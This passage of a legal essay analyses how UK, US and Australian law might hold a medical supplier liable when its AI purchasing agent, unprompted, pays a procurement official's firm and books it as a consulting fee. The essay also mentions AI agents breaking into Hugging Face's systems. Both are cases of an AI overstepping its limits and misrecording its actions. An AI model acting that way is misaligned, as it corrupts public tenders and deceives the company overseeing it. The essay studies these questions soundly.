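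Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) suggests that prosecutors who struggle to prove an individual's dishonesty may turn to more technical offences, which they can now attribute to the company. One possible offence is under the Companies Act 2006, which requires a company to keep records that explain its transactions. An officer who permits a breach commits an offence unless he acted honestly and the breach was excusable. That exception would probably protect a manager who knew nothing about the payment.

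### Books and controls under the FCPA

The FCPA's accounting provisions apply to issuers, broadly companies with securities registered in the United States, so a privately owned supplier would usually fall outside them. An issuer must keep books that accurately and fairly reflect its transactions in reasonable detail. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, its money is spent only as management has authorised.

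Neither duty depends on a bribe. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) notes that prosecutors and regulators often use the accounting provisions when they cannot prove bribery, because a false record can violate them even if it does not relate to an improper payment. The provisions would therefore apply even if the hospital in the tender case were American.

These duties also belong to the company itself. If its books are wrong, it has broken the rule, whether a clerk or an AI agent made the entry, and a court does not need to attribute anyone's state of mind to the company. In a civil case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, must show that the books were probably inaccurate or the controls probably inadequate, but it does not have to prove intent. A federal judge in Georgia confirmed this in *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments*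 in 1983.

The rule on books is fairly simple to apply to the $40,000. If the official's firm did no consulting, "consulting fee" is a false description of what the supplier bought. The SEC has treated similar labels as violations. In one case, employees of a subsidiary bribed Thai officials and the payments appeared in the parent company's books as legitimate expenses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Compliance Shortfall Leads to $10 Million Penalty for Foreign Bribery*.

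The law requires only the detail and assurance that prudent officials would want in running their own affairs, so the supplier might argue that its clerk reasonably relied on the firm's invoice. That argument does more to show that the clerk was not careless than that the entry was true. The supplier would have a stronger defence if the firm had done real work at a normal price, even if the AI agent had hired it to please the official.

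The controls are harder to judge. Management gave the AI agent an account and a limit, so the supplier could argue that management had authorised every payment within that limit. The SEC would answer that management had authorised only payments for genuine services, and that a limit doesn't show whether a service is genuine. One bad payment does not prove that the system was inadequate. If new payees needed approval and somebody regularly compared invoices with work received, the supplier could argue that its controls were reasonable and the AI agent had bypassed them. That argument would be weak if the agent could add a payee, describe the service and release $40,000 without any check.

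### When bad accounting is a crime

These violations are crimes only if a person knowingly falsifies a record, circumvents the controls or fails to implement a system of controls. The general penalty provision for securities crimes also requires a wilful violation. The maximum fine for a company is $25 million, and an individual can go to prison for up to twenty years.

In the unforeseen-payment version, a clerk who honestly copied "consulting fee" from an invoice committed no crime, and neither did the supplier. The sales employee who wanted the official paid might say he left the false label to the AI agent. A jury may not believe him, because someone who wants a secret bribe usually expects the books to disguise it.

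The manager who ignored the warning is at greater risk from this offence than from the ban on bribery, because it doesn't require an intent to influence an official and wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. If he was told that the AI agent disguised payments to officials' firms, and he refused to let anyone add an ownership check, prosecutors could argue that he knowingly failed to implement controls. His lawyers would respond that the supplier had a system of controls despite the missing check, and would dispute that he acted wilfully.

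Collective knowledge might help prosecutors here too. The clerk knew how the supplier had recorded the payment and the salesman knew who owned the firm, so together they knew enough to suspect a false entry. In *Bank of New England*, the court allowed a jury to find wilfulness in flagrant indifference to a reporting duty. The duty to keep accurate books is closer to that reporting duty than the ban on bribery is, although a court might not accept indifference as wilfulness under the securities statutes.

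### Enforcement in 2026

The SEC has almost stopped enforcing the FCPA. It brought no FCPA cases in 2025, the first such year since 1999, according to Jaeger in Compliance Week. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the SEC had brought none in 2026 either, as of 16 July, and had closed several older investigations without action. Gibson Dunn says the SEC's specialist FCPA unit has apparently been disbanded.

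The SEC still enforces the accounting rules. In April 2026 it settled with the manufacturer Key Tronic, whose employees had made false inventory entries that raised its reported income. The case involved no bribery, and the SEC did not charge fraud. Cooley's *Key Tronic Case Shows SEC Isn't Ignoring Controls Violations* (2026) calls it the first non-fraud case against a public company under the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins.

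Key Tronic paid no penalty, and two executives paid $35,000 between them. Bandy, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) infer in *SEC's Recent Public Company Settlement Provides Guidance for Corporate Resolutions* that the SEC could not identify any benefit to the company. The SEC also credited Key Tronic for investigating an internal complaint immediately and correcting its accounts. The medical supplier would find it harder to avoid a penalty because it won a contract after its false entry, though prompt correction should help.

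Bandy and colleagues also think that the SEC is moving away from untested theories about internal controls. A company's control over who can spend its money is a traditional accounting matter, even when the spender is an AI agent, though a case about one might sound like an untested theory. The greater obstacle is the priority the SEC gives such cases. Margaret Ryan, then the SEC's enforcement director, said violations of this kind were "not necessarily" on a par with fraud, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

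The Justice Department has been more active, mainly against individuals. In May 2026 a former finance director of the waste company Stericycle pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the bribery and accounting provisions, according to Miller Chevalier. The indictment alleged that he and others had falsified the company's books to hide about $10.5 million in bribes. In October a former executive, Charles Finkel, admitted conspiring to violate the FCPA in a case about payments to a consulting company owned by a Brazilian official's wife, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). That scheme resembles the tender case, except that humans arranged the payments.

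### What each route achieves

| Route | Who brings it | Whose guilt or knowledge is necessary? | Sanction for the company | Does it cover the unforeseen payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent bribery | UK prosecutors | An associated person who committed bribery | Unlimited fine | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud | UK prosecutors | An associated person who committed fraud | Unlimited fine | No |
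| FCPA accounting provisions, civil | SEC | Nobody's | Civil penalty and loss of profits | Probably, if the supplier is an issuer |
| FCPA accounting provisions, criminal | Justice Department | Someone who knowingly and wilfully broke the rules | Fine of up to $25 million | No |

The civil penalty for one false entry might be small, but the SEC can also ask a court to order disgorgement, which makes a defendant give up profits from a violation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$6.5 Million Penalty for FCPA Violations in China* describes a settlement over trips for officials at state-owned health facilities. The company admitted no bribery offence and faced only accounting charges, but $4.5 million of the total was disgorgement and interest. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made disgorgement easier to obtain by holding in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC need not prove that investors lost money.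 If the supplier earned $2 million from the hospital contract, it could lose much more than the $40,000, although the SEC would have to connect the profit to the accounting violation.

The routes also differ in what they blame the company for. A conviction under section 7 establishes that somebody paid a bribe for the company and that the company's procedures did not excuse it. A civil accounting case can end with an order that describes the payment to the official in detail, but the violation is a false entry or a weak control. That is arguably the fairer description of the unforeseen payment, since nobody at the supplier wanted to corrupt anyone. The hospital's other bidders, who lost the contract because of a $40,000 payment, may think it understates the wrong.

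## Should the law treat the agent as part of the company's mind or workforce?

If nobody foresaw the payment, existing law allows at most a civil accounting case against the supplier. Some legal scholars would go further and let a court find the company's intent in the AI agent's decisions or in the way the company organised its work. Others would create offences that do not require intent.

### Software as part of the company's mind

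Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, took the most direct approach in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He adapted the extended mind thesis, a philosophical theory that a person's mind includes anything that helps enough with remembering or deciding, even if it is outside the brain. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* gives rolodexes and calculators as examples. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who developed the theory, imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes a museum is at a certain address even before he looks it up, just as someone who has memorised the address does.

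Diamantis concludes that courts must sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide. Under the test he summarised for the Oxford Law Blogs, if an algorithm fills an employee's role, the company has the state of mind it would have had if its employees had followed the same pattern of behaviour.

Under this test, the supplier would probably be guilty of bribery for the unforeseen payment. Most juries would infer a corrupt purpose if a human sales representative had made the payment, so a court would attribute the same purpose to the supplier. The defence could reply that one payment is not a pattern. Slabe thinks prosecutors would often struggle to prove a pattern, because investigating how an advanced AI system behaved is complex and expensive.

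The comparison also assumes that conduct has the same explanation in software as in a person. But when an AI agent writes a false label such as "consulting fee", it may only have made a mistake, as the vending simulation suggested. A court that treated the agent like a salesman could convict the supplier of acting with a corrupt purpose when the agent had only made an error.

Otto's notebook suggests a deeper objection. It holds his belief about where the museum is, but the desire to go there is his own. Similarly, a company's computers could plausibly hold some of what the company knows, but it is less clear that they can hold a corporate desire that nobody at the company shares.

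Diamantis would answer that the theory also covers systems that improve decisions, and that a company should not escape liability by giving an employee's job to software. Lord Hoffmann's view of companies helps his argument because it leaves lawmakers free to write a rule that includes software. But they would still have to explain why a company deserves a conviction for corruption when everyone who works there is innocent.

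### Measuring what a company knows

The extended mind is easier to accept for knowledge, and Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tried to measure it. Perrier argues that what a company knows depends on how quickly and reliably it can find something out. A board that claims ignorance of a fact is in a much weaker position if a search would have found it in milliseconds than if archivists would have needed months. Slightly simplified in notation, the main formula is:

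**S(φ) = the highest value, over all π, of (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + T/τ)**

- φ is the fact in question, for example that the procurement official owns the firm.
- π is any procedure the company could use to establish that fact, such as an automated search followed by a human check.
- T is the expected cost of the procedure, for example in minutes.
- τ is a reference time that suits the context. If a procedure takes exactly this long, its score is halved.
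- ε is the procedure's total error rate.
- S(φ) is the company's knowledge score, between 0 and 1.

The total error rate, ε, combines three errors: failing to retrieve the right record (r), misstating it when an AI model writes the answer (g), and wrongly confirming or rejecting the answer (v). If these errors are independent, ε = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v). The company counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold, θ, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

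Suppose the reference time is one hour and the supplier has two ways to find out who owned the firm. An automated search of the company register, checked by a clerk, takes six minutes, with error rates of 5% for retrieval, 2% for the written answer and 1% for the check. An outside investigator takes 40 hours and is wrong 1% of the time.

| Procedure | Speed, 1 ÷ (1 + T/τ) | Reliability, 1 − ε | Score |
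|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search with a check | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Outside investigator | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The formula counts only the better procedure, so the supplier scores 0.84. That is above the threshold of 0.75, so the supplier counts as knowing that the official owned the firm, even though nobody ran the search. If the reference time were six minutes instead of an hour, the score would fall to 0.46 and the supplier would not count as knowing. The formula usefully shows that the result depends on the reference time, but a court would still have to choose that time.

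The score measures how easily the supplier could have known, which lawyers usually call constructive rather than actual knowledge. It also rises whenever a company buys better search tools, so a supplier that installed an ownership checker would "know" more about its payees than a careless competitor without one. Perrier partly answers this objection by treating a company's failure to test whether its procedures are reliable as a fault in itself.

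Perrier also suggests that a company may be wilfully blind if it avoids a cheap, fast search. That could help prosecutors make a case against the manager who ignored the warning, but even when a search is cheap, nobody may suspect that it is necessary.

Even a perfect score would not be enough to convict the supplier of bribery in the United States over the unforeseen payment, because the formula does not measure purpose. The score could matter more under the form of the UK's general bribery offence that requires only knowledge or belief. Prosecutors would still have to show that the supplier knew or believed that accepting the money would be improper, not just that it knew who owned the firm.

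### Software as part of the workforce

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis also proposes treating some algorithms as employees. He argues that a company employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it, and that the company should then be liable for harm the algorithm causes "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

Diamantis's *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), an earlier version of the idea, lists signs that a company controls an algorithm, such as having designed it, monitoring it, and being able to modify it, override it or shut it down. Diamantis thought Uber showed all of these signs with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg. He was less sure about Ventra Ionia, a car-parts manufacturer where a robot killed an employee, Wanda Holbrook, in 2015. Ventra Ionia apparently had not designed the robot, and it was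 unclear whether the company could have stopped it.

The medical supplier would probably meet the test for employing the AI agent. It set the agent's goal and budget, could read its messages, could switch it off and kept the hospital contract, although it did not design the underlying model. If the vendor ran the agent on its own servers and took a share of the proceeds, a court might find that both companies employed it.

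Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar arrangement for trade in ancient Rome. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but many ran businesses with a fund, the *peculium*, that their master let them manage. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. For other dealings connected with the fund, he was liable only up to its value. An AI agent with a payment account is in a somewhat similar position, but the Roman rules settled who paid a commercial debt and did not make the master guilty of a crime he knew nothing about.

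The hardest part of the employee model is finding the intent. Respondeat superior takes it from the employee, but an AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognises. In the 2021 article, Diamantis avoids the problem by applying the model only to acts and leaving intent to a separate theory. He mentions three such theories, and they could lead to different verdicts on the unforeseen payment:

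- William Laufer, a legal scholar, would consider what state of mind an average company of similar size and structure would have had. If most such companies would not have foreseen the payment, the supplier would be acquitted.
- Pamela Bucy, another legal scholar, would convict only if the company's "ethos" encouraged its agents to commit the crime. The result would depend on how the supplier ran its sales division.
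- Diamantis would infer the state of mind from the company's conduct, including what its software did. The supplier would probably be guilty.

A court that adopted the employee model would therefore still need the extended corporate mind theory, or something like it, to convict the company.

Treating the agent as part of the workforce could also discourage companies from controlling their software. A company that can monitor and override its AI agent is more likely to count as the agent's employer, so a cynical company might buy an agent that it has little power to stop. Diamantis says that ordinary respondeat superior could cover that situation, because an employee who authorised a dangerous machine without safeguards may be at fault. This works for Holbrook's death, since Michigan's wrongful death law covers neglect, but it would not work for bribery, because neglecting to install an override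 does not show a corrupt purpose.

He also accepts that the words "substantial control" are vague and would make trials expensive and unpredictable. A fixed rule, such as a dollar threshold for benefits, would be simpler, but companies would divide control and profits among themselves to stay below it.

In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a student article from New York University, Brady objects that an AI system is not much like an employee, because an employee may defy the company, whereas an AI system's conduct is inseparable from how the company designed it. She would treat the system as part of the company. Her approach makes more sense for software that a company builds and trains itself than for an agent it buys, as the medical supplier in the tender case did. That agent also did something nobody at the supplier wanted, much as a defiant employee might.

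In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) later proposed criteria for judging such schemes, including good outcomes, realistic prospects of adoption, and support for programming values such as explainability. He found that most existing schemes fail. Treating the agent as an employee does fairly well on outcomes, because it would give the supplier a strong reason to check whom its AI agent pays. But respondeat superior ignores precautions, so a careful supplier would be as guilty as a careless one.

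Diamantis thinks judges might adopt the model themselves by extending respondeat superior, since judges created that doctrine. That is plausible in civil cases, but a criminal court would have to overcome the problem of fair notice, so bribery law would probably need a statute. The model is weakest on explainability, because a supplier would get no credit for keeping records that made the AI agent's decisions easy to reconstruct, and those records might only give prosecutors better evidence.

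### Finding fault in the organisation

Australia already allows a court to attribute intention to a company based on its culture. Under section 12.3 of the federal Criminal Code, a company has the intention an offence requires if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. "Corporate culture" includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, either across the company or in the part of it where the offence took place.

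If the supplier were Australian, prosecutors might be able to convict it over the unforeseen payment. Suppose its sales division routinely gave AI agents payment accounts and targets, had no rule about officials and never reviewed new payees. A court could find that the supplier had failed to maintain a culture of compliance and treat the company as having intended the bribe.

The Code still requires, separately from intention, that an employee, agent or officer carried out the physical part of the offence, and software is probably none of these. Prosecutors would have to argue that the employee who deployed the AI agent made the payment and that the AI agent was only a tool. The act would then come from an innocent employee and the intention from the company's culture, which would be unusual.

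The main criticism of Australia's corporate culture provisions is that they treat bad management as intention. Failing to maintain a good culture seems much closer to negligence than to wanting to corrupt an official. Supporters can reply that a company's culture is better evidence of its own fault than one salesman's private thoughts are. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the provisions, so there is little experience to settle the question. In 2024 Australia also created an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which suggests that lawmakers did not think the culture provisions were enough.

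Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a more precise test, which she calls systems intentionality. In *Culpable Corporate Minds* (2021), she argues that a company reveals its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. A system is a way of getting something done, so a court can infer what the company intends from how the system operates, without finding an employee who had the same intention.

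The High Court of Australia considered a company's system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses to students who borrowed the fees from the government. It knew that recruiters might enrol people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt. Its safeguards included a call to check on new students and a process for withdrawing those who were not taking part. In 2015 the College dropped both to increase its revenue. The Court unanimously upheld the finding that this was unconscionable conduct. Some of the judges also discussed finding a company's state of mind in its systems, much as Bant proposes.

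The decision only modestly supports using her theory in a bribery trial. It was a civil consumer-law case, and unconscionable conduct does not require a purpose of exploiting anyone. The College's acting chief executive also knew about the risks, and the court held him liable too, so the judges did not have to find a state of mind that no human shared.

On Bant's theory, the unforeseen payment would probably not make the supplier guilty. The supplier's system consisted of a goal, a payment account and an AI agent, and its apparent purpose was to win tenders. The design reveals little about how the agent would win them, because the agent chose the method itself. The supplier could be guilty if it had removed an ownership check because it was losing tenders, as the College removed its safeguards to enrol more students.

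Bant's theory would matter most if several departments knew about earlier payments and each left the problem to another. Bant could then argue that the payments had become part of how the company won business, even though no employee had decided to continue them.

Companies keep many systems whose results they dislike, so keeping a system does not by itself show that a company intends its results. A hospital that keeps an appointment system with long waits, for example, does not intend patients to wait. A court could limit the inference of intent to results that help the system achieve its goal. The payments would meet that test because they help the supplier to win, whereas the waits do nothing for the hospital. Even with that limit, a court might mistake indifference for purpose.

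### Offences that do not require intent

Legislators could instead create an offence that doesn't require a corrupt purpose. Slabe proposed one in August 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

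Slabe modelled his proposed offence on the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud, but his version would not require anyone to have committed a crime. He describes it as, in substance, a negligence offence in which the company must prove that it was careful. He argues that American law already contains similar ideas. In *United States v. Park* (1975), for example, the Supreme Court upheld an executive's conviction for violations he had not personally committed.

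As drafted, his offence would not cover the tender case, because the supplier deployed the AI agent but did not develop it, and the harm from a $40,000 bribe is hard to quantify. A legislature could adapt the idea by making a company guilty if its AI agent gives an official a private benefit while he is deciding on the company's business, unless the company had reasonable precautions. The supplier would then be guilty over the unforeseen payment if it had let the agent add payees without any check. The offence might also catch legitimate fees, such as payments to hospital doctors who train their colleagues, so legislators would need to define the benefit carefully.

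Gervais and Nay favour a different model, the endangerment offence, which punishes someone for creating a serious risk even if no harm follows. The crime would be deploying an inadequately controlled AI system in a high-risk setting. They also think prosecutors could use recklessness more, because published evidence about AI agents makes it harder for companies to deny knowing the risks. But the supplier would not have been reckless if nobody there had thought about officials. A negligence standard, like the duty of reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin propose, would cover the supplier if a careful company would have foreseen the payment.

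Strict liability would make the supplier liable even if it had done everything right. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, doubts that a general rule is justified, because the risks of AI vary greatly by use, but he would accept strict liability for particular uses. Slabe is sympathetic to it in civil claims for compensation, but not in criminal law, where American courts mostly reserve it for regulatory offences with modest penalties. If courts convicted even companies that could prove they had taken every precaution, a conviction would be little evidence of wrongdoing.

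Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, a student comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, would move the law in the opposite direction by shielding people who use AI negligently from liability. Those who use it intentionally or recklessly to commit a crime would remain liable. His example is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a defamatory story that an AI system invented. The shield is attractive for someone who may not understand the technology, but it is harder to justify for a medical supplier that chose to give an AI agent $40,000 to spend and could have required a human to approve each new payee.

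### The case for leaving the gap

The strongest reason to leave bribery law alone is that a bribery conviction accuses the company of corruption. In the sugar case of 1909, the railroad also complained that a fine would punish innocent stockholders, but its managers had agreed to the rebates. Nobody at the supplier did anything comparable. A conviction could also bar the supplier from bidding for public contracts, which might hurt a company that sells to state hospitals far more than the fine would. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law.

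Liability could also discourage useful automation. Diamantis worries that strict liability for algorithms would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Slabe similarly contrasts AI with the transport of nuclear waste, which has such a narrow purpose that society loses little by deterring it. But this concern is weaker for payments than for AI in general. A supplier worried about liability could still let its AI agent find tenders and write bids, as long as a person approved new payees.

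Civil law may be enough for most harms. Petrin reviewed recent court decisions and found that judges can generally rely on existing rules because they consider what the company did, not whether the AI system was at fault. For instance, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information from its website's chatbot. Petrin expects real gaps in the rules to be rare, since harm usually results from a failure in design, testing or supervision. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, also suggest that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes when they cannot prove criminal intent.

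Bribery is a difficult case for this argument. Petrin himself identifies offences that require specific intent as one of the two places where a gap may remain. The victims of a bribe are also less likely to sue than a passenger whom a chatbot misled. A losing bidder may never learn about the payment, and would struggle to prove that it would otherwise have won. The hospital may prefer to keep its equipment and avoid a scandal. Slabe notes that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI after the break-in instead of suing it, which was commercially sensible but meant that no court would judge what had happened.

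### The incentive to automate wrongdoing

Diamantis's main argument against leaving the gap open is that it rewards companies for replacing people with software. An American company is guilty if its human sales representative pays a bribe, but not if its AI agent pays the same bribe unprompted. He expects companies to automate as a result before anyone has tested the software properly. He writes in *Employed Algorithms* that some have already begun to automate to limit their liability.

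If a company automates because it wants bribes paid, someone there has a corrupt purpose, so this case is not the main difficulty, though prosecutors may find that purpose hard to prove.

The gap matters more for a company that does not want bribes but would rather not pay to prevent them. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking every new payee costs the supplier $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of an improper payment from 4% to 1%. If such a payment would cost the supplier $2 million in fines and lost business, the check saves an average of $60,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the payment would lead only to a $500,000 civil settlement, the check saves an average of $15,000, and a supplier that cares only about money will skip it.

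In this example, a civil penalty of $2 million would have the same effect as a bribery conviction that cost the company the same amount. The incentive argument therefore supports making companies pay more when their AI agents bribe officials, but it does not require a court to find that the company was corrupt.

A defence for reasonable precautions would strengthen the incentive further. Under a rule that ignored precautions, the supplier in the example would still face a 1% chance of losing $2 million after buying the check. With the defence, the check would protect it from that risk too, making the check worth up to $80,000 a year. An offence of failing to prevent improper payments by AI agents could include this defence, whereas treating the agent as an employee would not provide it.
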